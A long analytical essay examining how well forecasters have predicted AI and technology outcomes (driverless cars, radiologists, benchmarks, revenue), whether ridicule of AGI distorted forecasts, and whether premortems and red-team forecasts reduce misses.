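The data are sparse, but the groups' forecasts seem to differ substantially. Researchers working directly on AGI were the most optimistic, perhaps because people who think AGI is far away tend to work on something else. Nobody can yet say which group was the most accurate, since most of the predicted dates are still in the future.

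Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 failed predictions were for about as many years ahead as the rest, and they suspected that newer predictions contained the same errors. The similarity is weak evidence for this, because a prediction of "in 20 years" made in 2012 may still be right even though the same prediction made in 1965 was wrong.

### Driverless cars

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist with 50 years in AI, keeps a list of 20 predictions about driverless cars that company executives had made by 2017. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the target dates for 18 of them had arrived and that none of the 18 had come true, even late. Because the predictions predate the outcomes, they are a fairer sample than a collection of famous failures. But all 18 depended on much the same technology, so one long delay was enough to make them all wrong.

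Brooks's verdict also depends on a strict definition of "driverless". In January 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By his own account, Google's sister company Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this in 2024. He doesn't count it because remote staff can tell a car what to do when it gets stuck. If Waymo's service counts, driverless taxis arrived a few years later than executives had promised, but several years earlier than Brooks predicted.

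Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It gave about 1.5 million driverless rides in California that month, a record for the state, but its cars had no passenger for nearly half of their miles (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). A few months earlier, Brooks had expected Waymo to reach ten major cities during 2026 and thought it could not reach 50 by the end of 2027 (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*). The 2027 prediction still looks right, because Waymo would have to more than triple its number of cities in 16 months.

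Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers across 270 million driverless miles. But *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred them from freeways on 11 November 2026, after three had entered a construction closure and another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

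Its competitors are further behind. General Motors closed its driverless taxi company, Cruise, in December 2024. In January 2026, Brooks reported that Amazon's Zoox covered only small areas of two cities and that Tesla's taxis still carried an employee with paying customers. In 2017 people mostly imagined a private car that would take its owner anywhere, but the companies have since narrowed the goal to taxis in chosen areas.

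A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 shows why the last part of the problem takes so long. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but sometimes to request confirmation from a person first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that staff could not keep up, and waiting cars blocked intersections. A score of 99.9% would be almost perfect on a benchmark, but at half a million rides a week, the same success rate would mean 500 rides going badly wrong each week.

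### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. According to The New Republic, he called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added, "It might be 10 years." The five-year and ten-year periods have both ended.

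The number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% since then, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, now has 55% more radiologists, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. US hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025. The government expects radiology employment to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

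Following Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have left hospitals with no new ones from about 2021 or 2022, because radiologists often train for five or six years after medical school. Meanwhile, radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made scans cheaper and faster to produce.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction about reading images from his advice about training doctors. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on regulation, insurance and how radiologists spend their time. They spend only about a third of it reading scans. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, so a hospital that replaced its radiologists would lose those payments.

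In 2025 Hinton said he had been speaking only about image analysis. Even that narrower forecast was too early, because most radiology models at the time could look for only one condition in one type of image. A radiologist would have had to switch between dozens of models to cover a modest share of a day's work.

Gans thinks radiology should make us more confident that AI will not displace workers, because radiologists seemed to be among the workers most at risk and have done well. This is reasonable evidence that automating one task need not eliminate a job. It is weaker evidence about AI that can do most of a job's tasks, since hospitals have mainly used narrow tools. Dario Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years concerns much more general systems, and those five years have not passed.

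### Public concern, hydrogen and carbon capture

Neither the executives nor Hinton attached probabilities to their predictions, but the AI Digest survey and the XPT contain some numerical overestimates. The AI Digest respondents predicted what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The share was about 0.4% in late 2024, the median forecast was 2%, and the outcome was about 0.6%.

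Epoch AI found that some of the people who forecast more than 5% had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to alarm the public. But the question counted people worried about AI only if they considered it more important than prices, immigration, crime and every other issue. In a poll of 1,000 people, 0.6% is six people and 2% is twenty, so Epoch AI is right not to read too much into the exact numbers. Many forecasters probably just chose a small round number.

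In the XPT, forecasters made larger errors about climate technology, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, tonnes a year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

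The forecasts for carbon capture were 32 and 60 times too high. Capturing more carbon requires financing and building large plants, and the forecasts were made only two years before the result. A forecaster who counts announced plants will overestimate how much carbon is captured whenever construction runs late.

### Capability and adoption

The table below sorts the main errors by subject, including those in earlier surveys and tournaments.

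| Subject | Forecasters expected too little | Forecasters expected too much |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do in tests and on set problems | MATH, MMLU, Olympiad gold, Cybench, the virology test, Millennium problems | Chess by 1968, Angry Birds by 2022, altered images in 2022, SWE-bench Verified in 2025 |
| Use, construction and public reaction | AI companies' revenue | Driverless cars, radiologists' jobs, public concern, green hydrogen, carbon capture |

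In most of the modern errors, people either underestimate what AI can do in tests or overestimate how fast it will change the world outside them. Epoch AI quotes a similar observation from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as the pessimists predict.

The pattern could simply reflect who was forecasting if different people made the two kinds of error. Executives with something to sell made the promises about driverless cars, while superforecasters and academics made many of the low forecasts for benchmarks. The best evidence therefore comes from people who forecast both kinds of outcome. XPT participants, AI Digest respondents and forecasters in the large Metaculus tournament all made both kinds of error, and Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was much better on technology than on politics. This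 suggests that the pattern doesn't depend only on who was forecasting, although there are few cases and it is easy to find a pattern when looking for one.

Brooks argues that people go wrong by assuming that research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change all move at the same speed. A company can train a better model in months and test it the same day, but a taxi service needs vehicles, depots, permits and staff in every city. His own record supports this, because he was too optimistic about physical products even though he was trying to be realistic. In 2018 he predicted that electric cars would make up 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027, and some readers called him a pessimist, but the share in 2025 was below 8.5%.

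Revenue is the clearest exception. Even the AI Digest respondents greatly underestimated it, and Epoch AI notes that this counts against Patel's rule. Revenue probably grew faster than expected because customers can start paying for a language model the day it comes out, without waiting for a factory or a new law. It can also grow quickly when a minority of heavy users, such as programmers, spend more, even if most people's lives barely change. If this is right, what matters is whether a product can spread online or needs construction, official permission or broad public agreement.

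Physical deployment can occasionally exceed expectations too. Brooks did not foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket, which flew 46 times in its first eight years and had flown 582 times by the start of 2026. SpaceX was its own customer for about half of those flights, so it could increase demand without waiting for anyone else.

The early predictions were far too optimistic about what computers could do. Researchers in 1958 had very weak machines and no reliable trend to extend. Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's performance on tests only in recent years, and that could reverse if progress slows.

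Armstrong and Sotala's paper contains a more general rule that has held up poorly. They thought people were quite good at predicting "grind", meaning results that follow from a lot of work and money, and much worse at predicting insight, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They were right that the proof's date would be hard to predict, but AI found it years before almost anyone expected. Driverless cars looked more like grind, with billions of dollars and large engineering teams behind them, and executives still missed every date they predicted.

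## Did the surprises cluster around outcomes the field found unthinkable?

Some of the largest misses concerned outcomes that a well-known person had dismissed, such as an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But forecasters made errors of similar size about subjects that carried no stigma, including contest mathematics and a laboratory test for virologists. The best-documented taboo in AI was against discussing human-level machines. Those machines do not exist yet, so nobody can score the forecasts that the taboo may have distorted.

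### How ridicule could lower a forecast

People sometimes misstate their views because they fear how others will react. The economist Timur Kuran calls this *preference falsification*. He used it to explain why hardly anyone foresaw the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe. Opponents of the governments had kept quiet, so they could not tell how many others agreed with them.

Adding one term to the Brier score shows how the same fear could affect a forecaster. Suppose a researcher believes that an outcome has probability p but states q, and that sounding credulous costs her reputation c times q. Her expected loss is

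(q − p)² + p(1 − p) + cq,

which is smallest when q = p − c/2. If she believes 15% and c is 0.2, she does best by stating 5%. Under the 10% rule, an outcome that she took fairly seriously then goes down as a miss. The same cost would lower a belief of 60% only to 50%, so ridicule does most of its damage to small probabilities. If nobody can trace the forecast to her, c is close to zero and she should say what she thinks.

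Psychologists call it *pluralistic ignorance* when most members of a group hold a view but each wrongly thinks that few others share it. This can distort even honest, anonymous forecasts, because someone who believes that all her colleagues disagree with her has good reason to doubt her own judgement and move her forecast towards what she thinks they believe.

Forecasters may also copy the group's median even when they don't fear anyone's opinion. If 30 people answer a question and each then moves halfway towards the median, the median stays the same and the spread halves. The group looks more certain, although nobody has learned anything about the subject. The XPT's reciprocal scoring gave people a reason to do this on long-range questions by paying them for predicting one another's answers. One reader of Planned Obsolescence had talked with superforecasters and found that they seemed to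 defer to each other a lot. The reader thought this made sense, since people in tournaments learn that superforecasters are usually right. This is one person's impression, but such deference would be most harmful on a subject where the group's past success is a poor guide.

Ridicule could have its greatest effect before anyone makes a forecast. A scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they actually believe, but nothing comparable rewards a person for proposing a question that sounds silly, so the only incentive left is to protect their reputation.

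### The reluctance to discuss human-level AI

The founders of AI talked freely about machines as intelligent as people. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old predictions to their original sources, found that few experts discussed such machines as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. That year the British government received the Lighthill report, which led it to end support for AI at all but two universities. American military funding fell at about the same time. Historians disagree about how bad the decade was. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, counted 1975 to 1985 as boom years.

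Few people put a date on human-level AI in this period. One collection of published predictions contains only three from between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Muehlhauser knew of no expert survey between Donald Michie's in 1972 and one in 2005. The collection may have gaps, since its compilers probably included what was easiest to find. Some of the surviving remarks are very guarded. In 1977 John McCarthy, who had given the field its name, said human-level AI would take "five to 500 years", a range so wide that it is unlikely to be wrong but is no use for planning.

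Researchers openly worried about their standing. In 1976 Drew McDermott described AI as "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". Marvin Minsky had written in 1967 that the AI problem would be substantially solved within a generation. By 1982, according to American Heritage (2001), he was calling it "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken". Patrick Winston of MIT complained in 1982 that researchers short of money had locked themselves into exaggerating more and more.

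Funding had returned by then, mostly for expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) reproduces a panel discussion from 1984. McDermott opened it by describing "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than about four years, who feared that inflated expectations would end in disaster. The panel introduced the term "AI winter", and McDermott wanted researchers to prevent one "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public". He was asking his colleagues to promise less, not to keep quiet, but a cautious young researcher might well have done both.

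Concern about an AI winter outlasted the boom. Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, recalls that it continued between 1993 and 1995. Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, wrote that researchers had moved from general problem-solving to specialised programs, and he hoped they were about to move back. He also complained that concern for respectability had had a "stultifying effect" on some of his colleagues. As he heard it, they reasoned that the field had at last made solid progress, so "let us not risk losing our respectability". The philosopher Nick Bostrom quoted the complaint in 2014, and Santilli, who reproduces the passage, thinks researchers this century avoided the subject for fear of looking like cranks.

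In his history of AI, Nilsson (2010) wrote that the idea of a "singularity", a runaway process of machines improving themselves, had "provoked much derision". He expected human-level AI sometime this century but declined to be more precise. Fear of derision was not the only reason researchers avoided that goal; Pat Hayes and Ken Ford rejected it on the grounds that human cognition is not in short supply. Some sceptics also made predictions that could be scored. In 2002, for example, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil $20,000 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029.

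Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, used to bring up AGI with job applicants to see how they reacted. "A lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers," he told TIME in 2023. His co-founder Demis Hassabis paused on stage in August 2010 before saying the term, according to an account published by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers. The writer took the pause as a sign of how bold the ambition was, but Hassabis may just have been nervous.

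The reluctance faded as companies adopted AGI as an open goal and their systems improved. By 2023 about 600 DeepMind employees, a quarter of the staff, belonged to an internal AGI group. Legg had said in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and by his account Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, thought he was "pretty crazy". Both changed their minds in 2023 and said it would take five to 20 years. But in the letter *Artificial General Intelligence*, a researcher who had helped organise a workshop on human-level AI nearly 17 years earlier writes that the topic was controversial then "and remains so today".

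It is hard to tell how much of this silence came from a taboo, because researchers would also have gone quiet if they had simply learned from past mistakes. People who had promised human-level AI by 1980 were wrong, and for decades afterwards anyone who declined to predict it soon was right. The best sign that a taboo also played a part is that researchers gave fairly early dates when someone asked them privately. In Müller and Bostrom's polls of 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, while Legg's colleagues were still laughing at his forecast of 2028. However, some respondents came from a conference on AGI, so the polls may overstate how many ordinary AI researchers expected it that early.

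Doubt about AI progress was once just as unwelcome. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the methods of the time would not lead to general intelligence. AI researchers hardly responded to his critique, and often misrepresented it when they did, according to Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser finds the critique largely correct, though he admits that he read it knowing how the next 50 years had turned out. If he is right, a community's sense of what is absurd can make its forecasts too early as well as too late.

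### What do experts think their colleagues believe?

Testing for pluralistic ignorance requires asking people for their own view and for their guess at everyone else's. Caviola and Saad (2025) did this in *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey of 67 people in February and March 2025. It covered digital minds, their term for computer systems capable of subjective experience. Participants estimated the probability that somebody would create one by 2040, then guessed the median answer of the other experts in their own group. Part of their pay depended on the accuracy of their guesses.

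| Group | People | Average guess at the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI experts thought their colleagues were much more sceptical than they were, and the 18-point gap is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01). Caviola and Saad mention professional pressure as a possible reason, since predictions of early dates seem rarer than they are when people keep quiet about them. They also suggest that participants may have believed they had special insight, thought other people were too conservative, or failed to allow for the kind of person who answers such a survey. They rightly consider it difficult to draw firm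 conclusions.

The whole pattern may have a simpler explanation. Four of the five groups guessed between 30% and 33%, although their actual medians ranged from 15% to 50%. The table would look much the same if people had little idea what their group thought and picked a moderately sceptical number. That would explain why the AI experts guessed too low and the forecasters too high, even if nobody felt any pressure.

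The sample makes the AI experts' gap harder to interpret. Most participants had some connection to effective altruism, the LessWrong website or AI safety, where people take digital minds more seriously than elsewhere. An AI expert who pictured the whole profession would have guessed too low for this sample, even with perfect knowledge of the profession. Caviola and Saad also did not compare participants' answers with their public statements, a comparison that would reveal preference falsification.

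The survey also cannot show whether people who misjudge their colleagues make worse forecasts. There is no agreed test for subjective experience in a machine, so it may never be possible to score these forecasts. Caviola and Saad checked whether people who were good at guessing their peers' answers held different views on the other questions, but found no statistically significant differences after correcting for about 50 comparisons.

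### Twelve outcomes and a coding rule

A test of whether surprises cluster around ridiculed outcomes must identify those outcomes without hindsight. The table below therefore counts an outcome as ridiculed only if a named person in the field dismissed it on record before it was settled. Calling the opposite result obvious counts as a dismissal. "None known" is weak evidence, because a thorough search of old talks and posts would probably turn up more dismissals.

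| Outcome | Dismissal on record | Forecasters expected | Size of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | Gary Marcus, 2024 | Too little | Median nine years late |
| AI solves a Millennium problem, 2026 | Marcus, 2025 | Too little | Median about 28 years late |
| AI wins Olympiad gold, 2025 | None known | Too little | 2.3% and 8.6% in the XPT |
| MATH score, 2022 | None by a named person | Too little | 12.7% against 50.3% |
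| ChatGPT does five tasks on the ESPAI list, 2022 | None known | Too little | Four to ten years expected, months needed |
| AI matches virologists on a troubleshooting test, 2025 | None known | Too little | Median about five years late |
| Cybench score, 2025 | None known | Too little | 62% against 82% |
| AI companies' revenue, 2025 | None known | Too little | $16bn against $30.4bn |
| FrontierMath score, 2025 | None known | About right | 40% against 40.7% |
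| Hospitals still need radiologists, 2026 | Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Too much | Number of US radiologists up about 10% |
| Driverless cars miss their target dates | None known | Too much | All 18 dates missed |
| Few Americans rank technology as the top problem, 2025 | None known | Too much | 2% against 0.6% |

Forecasters were badly wrong about all three outcomes that have a dismissal on record, but also about several of the other nine. By the definition used here, the first six outcomes in the table were implausible, and only two of those have a dismissal on record. If the three dismissals were scattered at random over the 12 rows, two or more would land on implausible outcomes half the time. Hinton gave no probability, but a reader who takes "completely obvious" to mean near certainty would count seven implausible outcomes, including all three that were dismissed. Random placement would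 produce that overlap about one time in six.

Even this overstates the evidence, because Marcus made two of the three dismissals and both concern mathematics. Häggström recalls that in September 2024 Marcus rebuked an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus's 2025 remark was about Eric Schmidt's forecast for mathematics in general, so applying it to the Millennium problems takes some judgement. On a strict reading, Marcus might also count as a commentator on AI rather than someone in the field. That would leave only the dismissal by Hinton, who erred by expecting too much of AI.

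A looser rule that counted unnamed people would favor the opposite answer, because it would include the person who told Jacob Steinhardt's group that the MATH benchmark was pointless. The case for including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter is weaker. He recalled having felt that it would take "hundreds of years" to build anything remotely like a human mind, but Planned Obsolescence quotes him from an interview he gave after the surprise, and people's memories of what they once believed are unreliable.

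This small table was chosen with hindsight, and the selection favours the idea that ridicule leads to error. Wrong dismissals get repeated for years after correct ones are forgotten. The table also includes only outcomes that occurred, so it leaves out correct dismissals, such as those of Elon Musk's failed prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A list of all dismissed claims, including those that proved false, would make the critics look much better.

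Nobody seems to have published a systematic study of this question. One could start with the 39 tasks in the 2023 ESPAI, which AI Impacts chose before anyone knew the results. Researchers who did not know how each task turned out could search what people in the field wrote before the survey and mark the tasks that somebody had ridiculed. They could then compare the forecast errors on those tasks with the errors on the rest. Until someone does this, the record is consistent with ridicule having a moderate effect or none.

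### What the rival explanations predict

Ridicule is only one possible cause of the misses, and each of the others should leave a different pattern.

| Explanation | The pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Social pressure | Errors on embarrassing outcomes, smaller in private or anonymous answers |
| Misread growth | Forecasts too low for anything that grows exponentially, and sometimes too high near a ceiling |
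| Stale forecasts | Errors that shrink when people answer afresh |
| Too few forecasters | Errors in both directions, smaller in larger groups |
| Real unpredictability | Errors in both directions, about as often as stated intervals imply, with insiders surprised too |

Fear of ridicule should matter least when forecasters are anonymous. Yet the ESPAI, which does not publish answers under respondents' names, still gave a date of 2054 for a Millennium problem. Planned Obsolescence reports that many machine-learning academics said in private that the progress had surprised them after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. If they had secretly expected it, they would have had little reason to claim surprise in private. The OpenAI researchers who spent millions of dollars on the Millennium problems can hardly have found the idea ridiculous, but according to Noam Brown they did not expect it to work.

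These people seem to have believed their own low forecasts, so little of the numerical record can be explained by forecasters hiding their views. It is harder to rule out that they absorbed their disbelief from colleagues. Claude's 0.05% forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be an example. Claude has no career to protect, but it was trained on public statements by researchers who do, and it could reproduce their caution without sharing their reasons for it.

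Revenue is the best test of whether something other than unthinkability caused the surprises. No AI researcher risks mockery by predicting that a company will sell more subscriptions, yet the AI Digest respondents predicted only about half of what the companies earned. Epoch AI thinks these respondents were probably more bullish about near-term AI than almost anyone else. An out-of-date starting figure explains part of the error, but many respondents also seemed to expect revenue to double or triple, when it grew 4.8-fold.

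Errors about growth rates compound. A forecaster who expects a quantity to grow 2.5-fold a year when it grows 4.8-fold is too low by a factor of 1.9 after one year, 3.7 after two and about seven after three. After a few years, an ordinary mistake about growth can look like a refusal to consider the actual outcome. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that "we are inclined to extrapolate into the future along a straight line", while technology tends to grow exponentially. He thought this usually made predictions far too conservative.

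MATH fits the same explanation. When Steinhardt's group released the benchmark in 2021, they reported that "accuracy is increasing very slowly with model size" and concluded that researchers would need better algorithms to make much progress. The forecasters who expected 12.7% a year later were roughly continuing that trend, which is enough to explain their error without assuming they considered faster progress unthinkable.

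Forecasters who misread growth can also predict scores that are too high, because a score cannot rise for ever. Respondents made two such mistakes, neither related to embarrassment. They overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores partly because they expected them to climb quickly to the practical limit of about 90%, and some predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, roughly the highest average that its tasks allow.

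The FrontierMath forecasts are harder to explain by fear of ridicule. In the autumn of 2024, difficult mathematics was one of the main things sceptics said AI could not do, yet the AI Digest median forecast for the end of 2025 was within one point of the result. Part of that was luck, since forecasts made before and after the announcement of o3 erred in opposite directions. Someone defending the theory could reply that these respondents belonged to a community where predicting fast progress earns respect. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any accurate forecast could then be attributed to an absence of ridicule. Defenders would also have to explain why the same respondents were so wrong about revenue.

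People who expected rapid progress also made mistakes, mostly about politics. Daniel Kokotajlo exaggerated AI's effect on public opinion in his 2021 scenario, and some AI Digest respondents expected too much public alarm about AI. Nobody would have mocked them for predicting that voters would keep caring more about prices than about AI, so they more likely gave too much weight to the subject they spent their days thinking about. Epoch AI's writer remarks that economists often accuse him of being a "technologist" who overestimates the importance of his technology.

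Stale and scarce forecasts partly explain the mathematics results, where a few Metaculus users had left old dates unchanged, but they don't explain the AI Digest results. All 421 AI Digest respondents answered within a few weeks, and their combined forecast was nearly perfect on one question and off by half on another. A small group's errors should also fall in both directions, but almost all the large misses about what AI could do were too low.

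Some of the surprises were consistent with well-calibrated forecasts. In the AI Digest survey, 77% of the 80% intervals contained the true value, so most of those respondents' surprises were no larger than they had allowed for. The case for good calibration is much weaker for the superforecasters in the XPT, whose forecasts on four AI questions were probably too low to be explained by bad luck.

Misread growth therefore explains more of the table than any other explanation, although it explains little about radiologists or public concern. Ridicule may still be one reason people misread growth. Nardo credits the most successful forecasters of AI's abilities with taking the graphs seriously "even if they sound sci-fi". If someone extends a curve, finds that it leads to a machine proving famous theorems, and then lowers the forecast until it sounds sensible, they have misjudged growth for a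 social reason. The forecast alone can't show whether this happened, but the written explanations might if more people admitted to adjusting a number because it sounded absurd.

### Outcomes that nobody asked about

In June 2026, a US order restricted access to two of Anthropic's models. Two days earlier, LEAP's panel had forecast on a question that would have covered the order if a few words had been different. The question asked about first public releases, and both models were already public, so the panel's members can't be scored on the order.

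OpenAI's release of 722 solutions to open problems on 6 October may be a clearer example of an outcome no platform had asked about. Forecasters had questions about the next Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis and a list of 129 conjectures. A single success would settle each of these, so forecasters could not use them to say how likely AI was to solve several hundred important problems and publish them all on one day. Proving that no platform had asked about this would mean searching every archive as it stood before the release, and one obscure question would disprove it. But if such a question existed, it did not come up in the discussion of how surprised people were.

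The way forecasting questions are chosen can explain both gaps, even if ridicule played no part. Platforms prefer events that a simple rule can settle, such as a score on a named benchmark or a proof of a named conjecture. Both of the 2026 events were easy to describe afterwards, but beforehand a question writer would have had to pick them from thousands of equally specific possibilities. The two mathematical outcomes that Marcus dismissed did have questions, some of them open for years, so mockery evidently did not stop people from asking about them.

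The gaps affect every miss rate. Suppose a panel answers N questions and misses M of them, and U further important surprises occur that nobody asked about. Its miss rate is M/N, but the share of surprises among everything that mattered is

(M + U)/(N + U).

With ten misses in 100 questions, the miss rate is 10%. Counting ten surprises that no question covered would raise it to 18%, and counting 50 would raise it to 40%. Nobody knows how many such surprises there were, and listing them from memory doesn't give a fair estimate, because it leaves out the many more unasked events that didn't happen and that a forecaster would have been right to consider unlikely. The published rates therefore cover only the outcomes someone thought to ask about, and a panel could do very well on those while being unprepared for most of what was coming.

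Forecasting models can have the same kind of gap. Nardo's impression is that the AI Futures Project's models take the political response to AI as an input, so they produce no forecast of it to score. That may be wise, given how badly political predictions have done, but it means that a good record for those models wouldn't cover the political response, which increasingly determines how AI develops.

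A fairer estimate of U would start with a list of the year's most important AI events, drawn up by people with no interest in forecasting. Someone could then count how many had a matching question on any platform when the year began.

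## Do premortems and red-team forecasts reduce misses?

In a premortem, people imagine that a plan or forecast has already failed and explain why. In a red-team forecast, some members of a group are assigned to attack its prevailing view. Both methods make it acceptable to raise possibilities that might otherwise sound silly, so they ought to help most with outcomes that a field ridicules or avoids discussing. Experiments show that premortems lower people's confidence and help them think of more ways a plan could fail. But nobody seems to have scored either method on AI questions with known answers, and lower confidence improves a forecast only if the forecaster was overconfident.

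### How a premortem works

In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) describes a meeting for a team that knows the plan but has not started work. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete. Afterwards the manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

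In a premortem, team members assume the project has already failed and explain why, whereas in an ordinary review they discuss what might go wrong. Klein gives the example of a project to supply military planners with new algorithms. During the premortem, a team member who had said nothing in the long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. It turned out that the developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

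A premortem is easy to adapt to forecasts. The leader picks an outcome that the group thinks has a 5% chance, announces that it has happened, and asks everyone to write down how it happened. For example, XPT participants could have spent ten minutes in 2022 explaining how an AI had won Olympiad gold by 2025.

Klein's procedure, however, produces a better plan rather than the number a forecaster needs. In *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) recommend the method for defence reviews and add a useful step in which participants judge which failures are at all likely. They base their case for it on experience, not scored results.

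### What did the 1989 experiment measure?

Klein cites one experiment, by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins explains in *The premortem* that participants who treated an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than those who treated it as possible. The researchers counted the reasons but did not assess how good they were, so the extra ones could all have been wrong. Klein, however, says the experiment found that imagining an outcome had already happened made people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, which the researchers did not measure.

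Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010. Their abstract, in the *Book of Abstracts* from ISCRAM's crisis-management conference, describes 178 people who evaluated a university's plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. One group did a premortem, one listed pros and cons, one listed only cons, one wrote a critique and one served as a baseline. Participants rated their confidence in the plan several times. The premortem reduced confidence more than any other method, and Collins puts its effect at about twice that of either kind of list.

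According to the abstract, premortems are useful against overconfidence. But the researchers measured people's confidence in the plan without testing whether it would have worked. If the plan was good, the people who lost the most confidence in it ended up with the least accurate judgments.

Collins adds that after participants suggested improvements, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. That makes sense for a plan, since fixing a weakness makes success more likely. Forecasters usually can't change the outcome they are predicting. Explaining how AI might win a medal doesn't make the medal less likely, so a premortem can help a forecaster only by lowering their confidence.

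In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) later tested whether imagining any definite ending would have the same effect. They asked 53 students to evaluate a university's response to a security breach. Some imagined that the response had failed completely, some that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated task. Only the students who imagined failure lost significantly more confidence than those who did the unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups and individuals did not differ measurably.

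The strongest evidence for premortems comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or premortems. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in a project to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. The scenario came from a real project, so a panel could check each team's list against the serious problems that had surprised the original team. The panel did not know which method each team had used. Premortem teams found more of those problems and listed more risks that the panel rated as both creative and plausible.

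This study comes close to testing whether premortems help people foresee surprises, and the result is encouraging. But it involved only about 20 teams, and a team lost nothing by listing problems that never occurred. A forecaster who raises the probability of ten surprises and is right about one gets a worse score on the other nine.

The evidence is less favourable when people make actual predictions. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, in which 2,345 participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced their confidence, especially compared with imagining a good result. But people who did a premortem also tended to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and they did no more than other participants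 to improve their results. In the sports studies, participants could earn money for doing well and their options included doing more research and changing their predictions, but a premortem can't reduce misses if it lowers confidence without changing the forecast.

### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

A premortem probably works by producing something like hindsight bias in advance. Fischhoff and Beyth, who studied that bias, suggest that when people try to understand why something happened, they more readily notice facts that fit a coherent explanation. This helps them find reasons, but it also makes the event seem more inevitable than it was. Someone doing a premortem looks for the same kind of explanation for an event that may never happen.

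Psychologists have found that imagining an outcome can make people think it more likely. In 1978 John Carroll reported that people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 US presidential election thought a Carter victory more likely than people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning did. Derek Koehler reviewed many such experiments in 1991 and concluded that people become more confident in a claim when a task makes them treat it as true, even temporarily.

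Philip Tetlock, whose later research identified the first superforecasters, found that working through detailed scenarios can lead even experts to overestimate probabilities. After they did so, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%.

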